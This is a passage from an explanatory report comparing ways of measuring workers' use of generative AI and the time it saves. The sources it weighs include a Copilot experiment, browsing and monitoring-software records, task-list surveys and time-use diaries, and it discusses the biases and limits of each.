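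Regular users finished documents with several authors about 25% sooner but showed no such change on documents with a single author. This fits the coordination explanation badly, since the reverse would seem more likely if coordination were the main obstacle. Dillon and colleagues suggest that shared documents take longer and so leave more room for time savings, or that people feel more comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft text. The study also measures elapsed time, from the first edit until 90% of edits are done. This includes nights, weekends and days spent waiting for a colleague, so finishing three days sooner could involve very little saved work.

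The firms had volunteered to try Copilot early, and workers in both groups could use other chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. According to Dillon and colleagues, the company reviewed the paper for privacy but not for its results. The experiment tested the 2023 and 2024 versions of Copilot, which could do much less than today's agents.

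### Time online at home

Web browsing records show visits to chatbots alongside visits to other websites. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used such records to study what ChatGPT changed at home. The records come from Comscore, a market research company that gives households incentives, such as free software, to let it log every website they visit on a computer. The data cover more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024, and the main comparison uses 42,886 of them. The researchers removed computers labeled as belonging to an employer, so the study covers unpaid tasks such as studying, shopping and looking for a job.

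They first had to decide what people were doing on each site. For the 160,000 most visited domains, they collected each site owner's description and had an OpenAI model list five things a household could do there. The model then labeled each site productive, leisure or mixed, and gave advertising networks a separate label. Education, job search, shopping and health care count as productive, and games, films and social media as leisure.

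Two of the researchers labeled the top 70 sites by hand and reworded the model's instructions until its labels largely matched theirs. Since they tuned the instructions on those same sites, the match is weak evidence that the model labels the rest correctly. Every visit to a site also gets the same label, so all time on Google's search engine counted as productive, even though some of the searches must have been for leisure. That time made up a quarter of all productive time in 2021.

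Comparing ChatGPT adopters with everyone else doesn't isolate ChatGPT's effect on browsing, because something else may change both. Someone who loses a job, for example, may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore gave each household an exposure score based on its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The score is the share of browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could do or help with at least four of the five listed activities. They then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 for households with high and low scores in the same age group, income group and metropolitan area.

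A household one standard deviation higher on the score was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing grew about 4% more. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, didn't change measurably. If the extra 2.5 households in every hundred that adopted ChatGPT account for the entire 4%, adopting it multiplied their leisure time on the home computer by about 4.5.

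That number deserves little weight. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.1 to 18 times. The calculation also multiplies by roughly 40 the effect of anything else that might have led high scorers to spend more time on leisure sites by 2024. But the browsing of high and low scorers had not diverged in the year before ChatGPT came out, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

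Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and freed time for leisure. They also found that 80% of browsing in the half hour around each ChatGPT visit was on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than in matched periods among people who never used ChatGPT. Students, for example, often had a course website open.

Adopters' total browsing rose and their time on productive sites didn't fall, so the extra leisure can't have come out of time on those sites. The researchers instead infer an efficiency gain from the fact that people who spend more time online normally spend more time on productive sites too, but adopters didn't. They use a model of household time to convert this gap into a gain of 76% to 176%. The result depends on the model because the data don't measure how much the households got done. The data also exclude phones, televisions and everything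 offline, so a household that began watching its evening films on the laptop instead of the television would appear to have gained leisure.

### A comparison without random assignment

ActivTrak sells software that employers use to monitor which programs and websites their staff have open. Its *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) compares the activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time on email rose by 104%, time on chat and messaging by 145%, and time in business management tools by 94%. No category of activity fell, according to ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), which describes AI as an addition to existing work rather than a substitute for it.

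These increases look too large to be the effect of AI. The smallest in any category was 27%. If the categories covered the whole working day, a day of 8 hours and 44 minutes would have grown to more than 11 hours. But in ActivTrak's full dataset of 163,638 employees, the average workday became 2% shorter between 2023 and 2025. The categories may leave out much of the day, or the people in the before-and-after comparison may be unusual. Those people probably didn't use AI much, either. In *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* (2026), Altemus, who manages ActivTrak's research group, reports that 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. That is at most about five minutes a day, which seems too little to double someone's email.

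A more likely reason is that the people in ActivTrak's data weren't assigned AI at random. An analyst might start using a chatbot after a promotion or at the beginning of a large project, both of which bring more email anyway. ActivTrak's figures for email and chat have no comparison group that would reveal this. Its figures for focused time do have one, and they show a 9% drop for AI users and almost no change for people who didn't use AI, but people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. The Copilot experiment, which used random assignment, found that email time went down. It is much better evidence of AI's effect on email than ActivTrak's comparison, although the tools and years differ.

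ActivTrak also has a commercial interest in the subject. Altemus argues that few companies can measure what AI does for them, and ends by promoting an ActivTrak dashboard for measuring it. In a later analysis, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (2026), Altemus followed 120,620 users from the end of 2025 to mid-2026 and found that deep integration of AI into daily work was still rare.

### Applications are not tasks

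Researchers who classify chats can read the request, but those who use records of programs and websites have to guess the task from the program or site. The analyst's monthly report involves a spreadsheet, a browser, Word and several emails to the sales department. The analyst also uses Word to write a job advertisement. An hour in Word could therefore belong to several O*NET tasks, and no single program covers all the work in "Prepare research reports".

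AI makes the match between programs and tasks less stable. If an analyst starts drafting a report in a chatbot, hours move from Word to the browser. The record then suggests less writing and more web browsing, even if the report takes as long as before. Time spent in AI tools is also a poor measure of delegation, so some of the lightest AI users in ActivTrak's data could be delegating more than the heavy users. An analyst may spend a whole afternoon polishing headings with a chatbot, but only two minutes asking it to write an entire report.

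The time a window is open doesn't measure effort. An analyst may leave a spreadsheet open while talking to a colleague, or work out a report's main argument on the walk home. Most software deals with this by looking for clicks, keystrokes or opened messages, and treating a long enough gap between them as the end of work. But AI can change how many of these actions an hour of work involves. In the Copilot experiment, workers opened fewer emails, which could make their time on email look shorter than it was.

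*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used records of when developers at one company saved code, proposed changes and reviewed colleagues' work. After they adopted AI, the average time between a developer's first and last actions of the day grew by about 40 minutes, and the share of activity outside usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. But developers were also producing many more code changes, each of which left a timestamp. Someone who always worked until seven but used to save the last change at six would now seem to stay later. According to the paper, its figures therefore overstate any increase in hours. Screen recordings, which METR has used with software developers, avoid some of this guesswork, but someone has to watch and label them.

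### Work and workers that leave no record

Software records only the people who use it for work. The firms in the Copilot experiment recruited heavy users of Microsoft's programs, mostly early- and mid-career professionals such as analysts and project managers. Ten of the firms held video meetings mainly on software not made by Microsoft, so Dillon and colleagues dropped them from the results on meetings. Cooks, electricians, home health aides and shelf stockers barely appear in such data. Self-employed people rarely have an employer to install monitoring software.

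Software records capture only part of many jobs, and a partial record can be more misleading than none. A nurse's computer records the minutes spent typing notes but not the time at the bedside. If AI shortened the notes and the nurse spent the saved time with patients, the record would show only a drop in activity. Software would also miss the analyst's visits to suppliers, the hours the analyst spends training new staff, and any question the analyst asks a chatbot on a private phone.

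People may also behave differently because someone is recording them. An employee might leave a spreadsheet open through lunch to look busy, or keep a forbidden chatbot off the work computer. Comscore's households install the tracker knowingly and may do their more private browsing elsewhere. Random assignment removes part of this problem in the Copilot experiment, because Microsoft recorded both groups in the same way, but license holders may still have tried harder to use a tool that they knew their employer was testing. In ActivTrak's data, adoption can coincide with a company starting to encourage AI, when staff may want to appear both busier and keener on the new tools. In a comparison of the 180 days before and after adoption, that change in behavior would appear as an effect of AI on their work.

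## Surveys that show workers a list of tasks

Surveys can reach the many workers whom chat logs and software records miss, so researchers can use them to calculate task adoption rates. But nobody would read through all 2,040 of O*NET's detailed activities to mark the ones that belong to their job. Bick and colleagues therefore show each worker only ten activities in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64.

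### From a job title to ten tasks

Workers type in their job title, and an autocomplete menu offers matches from more than 40,000 titles. About 40% of workers accept a match. For the rest, an algorithm uses their job title and industry to propose the five most likely occupations. About 4% of all workers say none of these fits, and the researchers exclude them.

Bick and colleagues choose the ten tasks using O*NET's importance scores. Workers in each occupation have rated how important its task statements are to their job, and O*NET converts the average ratings to scores from 0 to 100. Bick and colleagues prefer detailed activities to task statements because the activities are shorter and easier to understand. For example, "Proofread documents, records, or other files to ensure accuracy" replaces a statement about typesetting pages and measuring the spacing with a printer's ruler. Detailed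 activities have no scores of their own, so they give each one the score of the task statement it belongs to, or the average if it covers several.

The market analyst, who might see "Prepare research reports" among the ten activities listed, marks every activity that is part of the job. Workers who said they use generative AI for their job then see the activities they marked and choose those for which they "regularly use" it. Everyone else counts as not using AI for any task. These two rounds of answers determine each activity's adoption rate, such as the 61% for research reports.

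Workers marked an average of 4.7 of the ten activities. Only 7% marked all ten, so few people could have ticked every box without thinking. A typical worker does about half of the tasks that O*NET ranks as most important for the occupation, so a job title is only a loose description of the job.

### Who answers, and how the researchers check the answers

The survey company Qualtrics recruits the respondents from its panel of about 15 million people, who sign up to take surveys for small payments. About 5,000 people answered in each of four waves, in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. Across the four waves, nearly 14,000 respondents were workers with a usable occupation. The researchers removed respondents who finished in less than half the usual time, would not promise thoughtful answers or seemed to be bots.

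A volunteer panel may not match the population, so Qualtrics invites people to fit targets for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. Bick and colleagues then correct the remaining differences with weights. For example, people with no education beyond high school made up 31% of the sample but 36% of the same age group in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly labor survey, so each of them counts as about 1.17 people. Correcting for education may make the sample match less well on age or income, so a program adjusts for each characteristic in turn and repeats the cycle until all of them match. The weights also adjust for employment and broad occupation.

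After weighting, the sample resembles government data even on some characteristics the researchers didn't adjust for, such as earnings and industry. The match is weaker for college majors. Before weighting, graduates in computing, mathematics and statistics were the most overrepresented. Since the weights don't include college major, some of this excess may remain, which would raise the estimated adoption rates.

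The answers are also fairly stable. Adoption rates in different waves have a correlation of about 0.8 for occupations and about 0.75 for tasks. Respondents therefore can't be answering mostly at random, but they could still be making the same mistake in every wave.

### Use is widespread but shallow

In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job, and they were spread across most kinds of work. In the four waves combined, over 80% of occupations and about 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%. About 16% of occupations had rates above 70%, but no task did, and fewer than 3% of tasks had rates above 50%.

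Among occupations, computer and information research scientists had the highest rate, at 87%, and animal caretakers had the lowest, at 5%. Among tasks, "Read documents to gather technical information" had the highest rate, at 61%, just ahead of research reports. Nobody in the sample used AI to drive trucks or to measure patients' height, weight or other physical attributes.

Bick and colleagues list any task with at least 20 answers, so rates for individual tasks can be quite uncertain. If none of 20 workers uses AI for a task, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. If 12 do, it could be from about 40% to 80%. The general pattern is much more reliable because it draws on over 55,000 answers, each about one worker and one task.

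The task someone does is a poor guide to whether they use AI for it, explaining only about 11% of the variation in use. (It would explain 100% if, for every task, either all workers used AI or none did.) Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%. Allowing for each worker's general tendency to use AI raises it much further, to 44%, though some of that tendency may just be a habit of ticking more boxes.

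This also affects how task rates combine into an occupation's rate, the share of its workers who use AI for at least one task. Suppose everyone in an occupation does five tasks, each with an adoption rate of 40%. If the same people use AI for all five, the occupation's rate is also 40%. If using AI for one task is unrelated to using it for the others, the rate is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. Real occupations fall between these two cases.

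Bick and colleagues suspect that people who learn to use AI for one task go on to use it for others. Among users in the same occupation, those who had used it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks. But these earlier users may have been keener on AI to begin with. To deal with this, the researchers looked at how often other people use AI for the rest of a worker's tasks. Suppose two analysts both train new staff, but one also writes research reports while the other arranges deliveries, for which almost nobody uses AI. If the report writer is more likely to use AI for training as well, experience using AI for reports may be the reason.

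By this method, raising AI use across a worker's other tasks by 10 percentage points makes the worker 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for a given task. The estimate would be too high if people who like AI also choose jobs with tasks that suit it. Comparing only people in the same detailed occupation would reduce this problem, but their tasks are so similar that the result is too imprecise to be useful. Learning is a reasonable explanation, but the survey data aren't enough to confirm it.

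### Exposure scores against adoption

Bick and colleagues used adoption rates for hundreds of occupations to test six of the exposure scores that many researchers use in place of data on actual use. Three are versions of a score by Eloundou and colleagues and assume increasingly capable AI. The others are by Felten and colleagues, by Webb, and by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, whose 2018 score was designed for machine learning.

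| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, least capable AI | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, middle version | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, most capable AI | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and colleagues | 53% | not available |
| Webb | 23% | not available |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | under 1% | not available |

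Bick and colleagues give the range across occupations as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the score from 2018. The best scores are useful for ranking occupations but much worse for predicting what a particular person does, since they explain 8% or 9% of the variation between individual workers. Even a worker's exact occupation explains less than 18%.

To find occupations where adoption doesn't match the exposure score, the researchers fitted a line that gives the usual adoption rate for each score. Receptionists fall furthest below the line, with only 7.6% using generative AI for their job against an expected 54%. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants are also far below it, at 17% against an expected 61%. Bick and colleagues point to confidential data, limited computer skills and fixed procedures as possible reasons for the low adoption.

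Surveys that ask workers about their own AI use can also miss substitution. If a clinic installs an AI system that answers the phone, the receptionist can truthfully report no AI use, even though the system now handles some of the receptionist's calls. A low adoption rate is therefore weak evidence that AI hasn't replaced any of the work in a job.

Some occupations had much higher adoption than expected. Adoption was 61% among construction equipment operators, against an expected 20%, and 49% among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, against 21%. The researchers point out that many workers in such occupations decide for themselves how to do their job. This explanation is convincing for chief executives, who also exceed their expected rate, but less so for laundry workers. An occupation needs only 20 respondents to be included, so chance or careless answers could easily produce a few results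 like these.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found a similar link between exposure and AI use in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, a set of face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. The share who used AI at work was 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of jobs and nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Part of this difference reflects who works in exposed occupations, since the estimated effect of exposure falls by about half when comparing people with similar education, computer use and workplaces.

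### Why the headline figures differ

Surveys from the spring and summer of 2026 estimate that 39% to 55% of American workers use AI. The 55% figure comes from the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, which covers the March 2026 wave of its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. The bureau asked workers whether they had used AI for any of 11 tasks, such as writing, coding or searching for information. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers.

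| Survey | Date | What counts as AI | What counts as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | May 2026 | Generative AI, such as ChatGPT | Uses it for the job, no period given | 45% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Second quarter of 2026 | Generative AI, such as ChatGPT | Used it for work last week | 39% |
| Census pulse survey | March 2026 | AI in general, including machine learning and voice recognition | Has used it for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% |
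| Northeastern survey | June–August 2026 | AI | Uses it for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Northeastern survey | June–August 2026 | AI | As above, or has tried it once or twice | 55% |
| European Working Conditions Survey | 2024 | AI that simplifies mental tasks or makes recommendations, such as ChatGPT | Uses it at work, no period given | 12% |

Much of the spread in the American figures comes from people who rarely use AI. In the Census Bureau data, 30% of those who had used AI at work hadn't done so in the last week. Removing them lowers the figure from 55% to about 39% (0.70 × 55%), the same as the weekly figure from the Real-Time Population Survey. In the Northeastern data, people who have tried AI only once or twice account for the whole difference between 45% and 55%.

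The two weekly figures probably match so closely partly by luck, because the definitions differ. Someone who dictates notes to a phone uses voice recognition, which the Census Bureau gave as an example of AI. The same person might well answer no to a question about generative AI that gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples.

A list of tasks can also remind people of times they used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a worker who answers no to the general question can't go on to mark which tasks they used AI for. The Census Bureau counted anyone who reported using AI for at least one task as an AI user. The most common task in its survey was searching for information or technical help, reported by 37% of workers. Some of them might not have thought of a quick search as using AI for their job.

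The wording of the list affects which tasks come out on top, too. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, gave users a short list of general tasks in earlier waves of the Real-Time Population Survey. Writing communications came first, with 40% of users ranking it among the two tasks where AI helped most. In the newer O*NET lists, reading technical documents and preparing research reports lead instead. The analyst who asks a chatbot to polish an email to a supplier may not find any item for it, because O*NET often treats writing as part of some larger task. (Chat logs have the opposite problem.)

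Surveys can produce similar figures while measuring different things. In June 2025, the Census Bureau's pulse survey asked whether anyone in the household had used AI for any purpose in the past two months. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, 57% said yes. That is close to the 55% of workers in March 2026, but it doesn't measure individual use or use for work. Surveys of firms give much lower figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, whereas about 41% of workers used generative AI. Managers may not know what their staff use, and each firm counts once regardless of how many people it employs.

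European estimates vary just as much. Henseke compares the 12% with a 2025 Eurostat survey, in which 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the past three months and 46.1% of those had used it for work. Multiplying the two gives about 15% of everyone in the age group, including people without a job, so the share of workers would be higher. In a telephone survey from 2024 and 2025, 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work in the past year.

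Europe's 12% also can't be fairly compared with America's 45%, because interviewers collected most of the European answers in the first half of 2024. Bick and colleagues put the American figure at 26.5% for August and November 2024, but in a September 2026 summary they give 33% for August 2024. Measuring growth therefore requires taking the earlier and later figures from the same version of the data.

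### Hours used and hours saved

Bick, Blandin and Deming measure how much workers use AI by asking those who used generative AI for work in the previous week how many workdays they used it and how long they used it on those days. Respondents choose from ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour.

Suppose the analyst worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on more than one day but not every day, for 15 minutes to an hour each time. The lowest possible total is two days of 15 minutes, or 1.25% of the week, and the highest is four days of one hour, or 10%. FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes a series called *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that takes the midpoint, about 5.6% here, and counts people who didn't use AI as zero. In November 2024, workers used AI for between 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours.

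To measure time saved, Bick and colleagues remind users how many hours they worked last week and ask them to estimate how many more they would have needed to complete "the same amount of work" without generative AI. This is close to the definition of substitution, because it compares human time for a given output. But workers have to imagine the comparison, and they may do so badly.

The researchers divide each user's hours saved by the hours that person worked. In November 2024, users saved an average of 5.4% of their work hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Since only about a quarter of workers used AI for their job, the savings came to 1.4% of all work hours. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) put that share at 2.2% for the second quarter of 2026.

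The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used AI for 6.3% of their hours in the same quarter. Dividing the 2.2% of hours saved by that 6.3% suggests that an hour spent with AI saves about 21 minutes. An 81-minute job would then take an hour. That is a saving of 26%, far below the 80% that Claude estimated from its own conversations. But the result depends heavily on using the midpoint for hours of AI use. With the lower and upper limits from November 2024, an hour with AI could have saved from 16 minutes to more than an hour.

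The answer options add more uncertainty. In November 2024, 20% of users said they saved four hours or more, the top option. If they saved exactly four hours, and those who chose an hour or less saved half an hour, the average user saved 2.1 hours. If the top group saved eight hours instead, the average was 2.9.

Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers report saving eight or more hours a week with AI, and that this group accounts for over half of all the hours saved. Another 24% use AI at least monthly and report saving between one and eight hours a week. If the 9% exaggerate, the true total would be much lower than the reported one.

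Workers can also lose time by using AI. The Census Bureau let respondents report this, and among people who had used AI at work in the last week, 10% said it saved no time and 3% said it made their work take longer. The options in the Real-Time Population Survey start at less than one hour saved, so nobody can report a loss, and the survey's averages may be a little too high as a result.

Estimating output from saved hours requires further assumptions. Bick and colleagues first give more weight to the hours of better-paid workers, who use AI more, which raises the share of hours saved in late 2024 from 1.4% to 1.9%. They then multiply by 0.57, an estimate of labor's share of production costs, to get a possible productivity gain of 1.1%. This assumes that people spend all the time they save on more work, since time spent on longer breaks would not add to output.

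Some employers seem to expect workers to do more with the time AI saves. Lazer and colleagues found that in workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more of them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Busy, ambitious workplaces may be quicker to adopt AI, which could explain part of the difference.

### What a task list leaves out

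Ten tasks can't cover a whole job, so an analyst who uses AI only for the task that O*NET ranks eleventh is counted as an AI user but not as using it for any task. Bick and colleagues checked whether the limit distorts the mix of tasks in the economy by comparing the tasks they showed with all those that O*NET assigns to the same occupations. Tasks that are common in the full list are mostly common in the short one too, with a correlation of 0.88. That is reassuring about the cut to ten, but both lists come from O*NET, so the comparison can't reveal work that O*NET lacks. An analyst may already spend hours each month checking a chatbot's figures without that task being on either list.

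A more serious problem arises when AI takes over a task completely. Suppose an AI system now produces an analyst's monthly report and sends it straight to the manager. The analyst no longer prepares research reports, so doesn't mark that task and isn't counted in the adoption rate. If this happened to many analysts, the rate could stay the same or fall. Fewer workers would mark the task in later waves, but the same drop could also occur if employers had hired different people or stopped ordering reports.

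The European interviewers asked more directly whether technology had changed workers' tasks. In Henseke's analysis, 24% of workers said it had removed some of their tasks, and 34% said it had created new ones. These questions covered all technology, so the answers could refer to a new cash register as well as a chatbot. Henseke compared broad occupations with more and less AI use across countries and found no clear effect on these changes. Only 12% of workers used AI, and mostly in early 2024, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

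The questions about time cover the whole week. If the analyst reports saving four hours and uses AI for reports, data analysis and marketing plans, nobody can tell which of the three became faster. The survey also doesn't measure how long each task takes, so it can't be used to calculate the productivity gain for a single task, which is needed for the output identity.

The undercount of AI built into other software could also grow. In the 2024 waves, 14% of adults said they used generative AI inside existing products such as Microsoft Copilot, and others may have done so without noticing. As software companies add more such features, use might rise while the reported adoption rate stays flat.

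Finally, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The Real-Time Population Survey and the Northeastern survey both rely on online volunteers. Weighting can correct for too many graduates but not for too many people who enjoy trying new software. A probability sample, drawn at random from the population, largely avoids this self-selection, although some of those chosen still refuse. The European survey uses one, and so does a March 2026 poll by Epoch AI (2026), whose online panel recruits people by their home address.

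Bick and colleagues tested for such a bias in two ways. They first ran their questions in another online survey in December 2024 and found that 27.1% of workers used generative AI for their job, close to the 26.5% in their own survey. But both surveys could attract the same kind of person, so a better test was the comparison with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled home addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of adults under 65 in the Pew survey had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29% who used it in the Real-Time Population Survey six to nine months later. This small difference makes a large bias in overall use unlikely, at least in 2024. However, Pew's figure covers any use of ChatGPT, so the comparison can't rule out that volunteers use AI for more of their work tasks than other people do.

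## Time-use diaries

In a time-use diary, people report what they did on one particular day, from start to finish. They don't have to imagine the same period without AI, as they do when a task-list survey asks how many hours AI saved them last week. Diaries also cover cooks, electricians and home health aides, who leave few traces in chat logs, and the hours office workers spend away from a screen. The main American source is the American Time Use Survey, which the Census Bureau has conducted for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since January 2003.

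### One day, in order

The American Time Use Survey draws its sample from households that have just finished their eighth and last interview for the Current Population Survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*, it selects about 2,050 of these households a month. It picks one person aged 15 or over from each, and nobody else may answer for that person. The bureau considered measuring how household members divide their time but left this out, citing limited budgets and concerns about data quality in its *Note to Reviewer*.

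An interviewer telephones and asks what the person was doing at 4 a.m. yesterday, then what came next, and so on until 4 a.m. today. The person says how long each episode lasted and, for most episodes, where it took place and who else was there. This part of the interview has no fixed script. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* chapter in its handbook explains, interviewers help people through gaps in memory and keep repeating the word "yesterday", so that nobody describes a usual day instead. (The Day Reconstruction Method, a related technique, adds questions about how people felt during each episode.)

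Coders give every episode a six-digit code. The first two digits stand for one of 17 major categories, and each further pair narrows the category. Making the bed, for example, is coded 020101, for household activities (02), housework (01) and interior cleaning (01). Two people code each diary independently, and a third settles any disagreement. All the coders also work as interviewers, so they know how much detail a code requires, but they never code their own interviews.

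The bureau assigns each person a day of the week in advance. Each weekday gets 10% of the sample, and Saturday and Sunday get 25% each. Half of the diaries therefore fall on weekends, which make up two sevenths of the week, so the bureau uses weights to correct for this. In 2025, 81% of employed people worked on an average weekday and 30% on an average weekend day. Giving weekdays five sevenths of the weight puts the figure for an average day at about 66%, whereas a simple average of the two would put it at about 56%.

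If the market analyst doesn't answer on a Tuesday, interviewers try again the next Tuesday, for up to eight weeks. In a 2001 field test, letting people switch to another day raised the response rate by about four percentage points but produced too many interviews on Wednesdays and too few on Fridays, and the bureau rejected the idea. People who can choose their day may also avoid their busiest ones, which would make the average workday look shorter than it is.

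Interviewers completed about 6,100 diaries in 2025, down from about 7,700 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) release. Because of the federal government shutdown, there are no diaries for September 30 to November 11. If interviews had continued at the same pace through those six weeks, the total would have been about 6,900, so the shutdown explains roughly half of the decline.

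The response rate averaged 35.7% in 2021–23 and has probably fallen since. The bureau expected about 23,900 eligible people a year, and if it had that many in 2024, its 7,700 interviews amount to a response rate of about 32%. Weights correct for differences between respondents and everyone else in age, sex, education and several other characteristics. They can't correct for busyness, so if people with long workdays are harder to reach by phone, the survey will miss some of the longest days.

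### Why the day has to add up

Many surveys ask people how many hours they usually work. To answer accurately, they have to decide what counts as a usual week, remember several of them, and average the hours. Most people probably give a round number instead, such as the 40 hours in their contract or the 60 hours they felt they worked in a bad week.

The hours in a time-use diary must add up to 24, so someone who overstates their workday by two hours has to take those hours from sleep, meals, travel or television. An interviewer recording the day in order will often notice that something doesn't fit. Respondents also don't have to add up their own hours, because researchers calculate them from the start and stop times they give.

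People's estimates of their working hours can differ greatly from diary records. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) updated a well-known 1990s comparison of the two measures. Americans who said they worked 75 hours a week or more overestimated by about 25 hours on average, judging by the diaries.

Some of that gap would appear even if people's guesses were right on average. Suppose everyone in a group works 50 hours a week, and their guesses range from 25 to 75. Researchers who look only at the people who guessed 75 will find that they overestimate by 25 hours, even though low guesses offset the high ones across the whole group. The comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt an individual's claim of a 75-hour week, but weaker evidence that surveys overstate the average.

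Frazis and Stewart, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found in 2004 that average work hours in the Current Population Survey were close to those in diaries from the same weeks. But the survey asks about only one week each month, usually the one that includes the 12th. Those weeks contain few public holidays, so people tend to work longer hours in them than in the rest of the year. Diaries cover nearly every day, including holidays.

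A diary that adds up to 24 hours can still be wrong, because someone can forget an errand and stretch the activities around it to fill the gap. Good interviewing seems to matter. NORC's *American Time Use Survey Testing Mode Effects Between Web and Telephone* compared diaries filled in online with those from telephone interviews, and the online ones had missing, incorrect and extra activities. The bureau hopes an online version could help with the falling response rate, so it may have to trade some accuracy for more diaries.

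### Eight hours under one code

The main obstacle to using these diaries for research on AI is that they don't separate the tasks within paid work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS 2025 Lexicon*, the list of activity codes, has a single code, 050101, for "work, main job". Its examples include reading and sending email, writing memos, doing research, calling customers, grading papers, attending conferences, hearing confession and surfing the internet.

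| Time | What the analyst did | What the diary records |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00–9:30 | Answered email | Work, main job (050101) |
| 9:30–12:00 | Had a chatbot draft the monthly report, then checked it | Work, main job (050101) |
| 12:00–12:30 | Did the laundry | Laundry (020102) |
| 12:30–14:00 | Met suppliers on a video call | Work, main job (050101) |
| 14:00–17:00 | Trained a new employee | Work, main job (050101) |

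The five rows would become three episodes: four hours of work, half an hour of laundry and four and a half hours of work. The diary would not distinguish the report from the email, or show that a chatbot wrote any of it.

The list is more precise about activities at the edges of people's jobs than about the work itself. Playing golf with a client falls under a code for sports and exercise as part of the job, and having lunch with one has its own code too. These distinctions make sense for a survey meant to measure how people balance work, family and leisure, because it has to separate work from leisure but doesn't have to separate an hour spent on a memo from an hour spent on a spreadsheet.

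Researchers can't fix the problem by recoding old diaries, because in most cases nobody wrote down what the person was working on. Interviewers type most answers in the respondent's own words, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Questionnaire* (2024) also gives them a menu of 12 common activities, including "Working at main job". When someone reports working, interviewers usually select that option, and the software fills in "work, main job".

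A time-use diary can't show most of what the output identity requires, including how common a task is, how long it takes and whether AI helped with it. If an analyst finishes a report in two hours with AI instead of ten without it, and spends the other eight on a second report, the diaries before and after are identical.

Diaries also make it hard to detect time that workers save with AI and then take as leisure on the job, as many did in Suh and Oh's Korean survey. Someone who finishes a report early and reads the news until five will probably tell an interviewer "I worked until five", and the lexicon even lists surfing the internet among the examples of work. The diary would then show a workday of the same length, even though AI had replaced some of the person's labor.

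The diaries are still useful because they record when paid work starts and stops, how much of it takes place at home, and, since 2010, whether people were with a boss, co-workers or customers. If AI let people go home earlier, the diaries would eventually show it. They would also show if people started working in the evening, or spent more of the day alone because they were asking a chatbot instead of a colleague.

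Any change in total hours is likely to be small, though. Workers in the Real-Time Population Survey reported time savings equal to 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Full-time employees work an average of 8.1 hours on days they work, so taking all the saved time off would shorten the average workday by only about 11 minutes.

Diaries are much more informative about unpaid tasks, which have finer codes. There are separate codes for comparing prices, looking for a job, doing homework for a degree and managing the household. Blank and colleagues had to infer such activities from the websites that households visited on a computer. A diary includes them wherever they happen, as well as activities such as watching television. But the American survey still omits chatbot use because it records only one main activity at a time, apart from care of young children. If a parent asks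 a chatbot for a recipe while cooking, the diary records only the cooking.

Time-use diaries record human time, so they leave out the time an AI agent spends working. If an agent spends an hour on a report while an analyst has lunch, the diary records an hour of lunch. This is an advantage for measuring substitution, because people can't inflate the total by counting the hours their software was running.

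### European diaries

At least 32 other countries collect time-use data, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many European surveys follow common guidelines from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. People fill in the diary themselves, which divides the day into 144 ten-minute slots. For each slot, they write their main activity in one column and anything else they did in another.

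The second column records activities that the American survey leaves out, such as listening to the radio while ironing. But fixed slots can miss short activities. The analyst might send a chatbot three two-minute requests during a morning, and none would fill a slot. The American survey allows episodes of any length, but few people would mention something so short in a phone interview.

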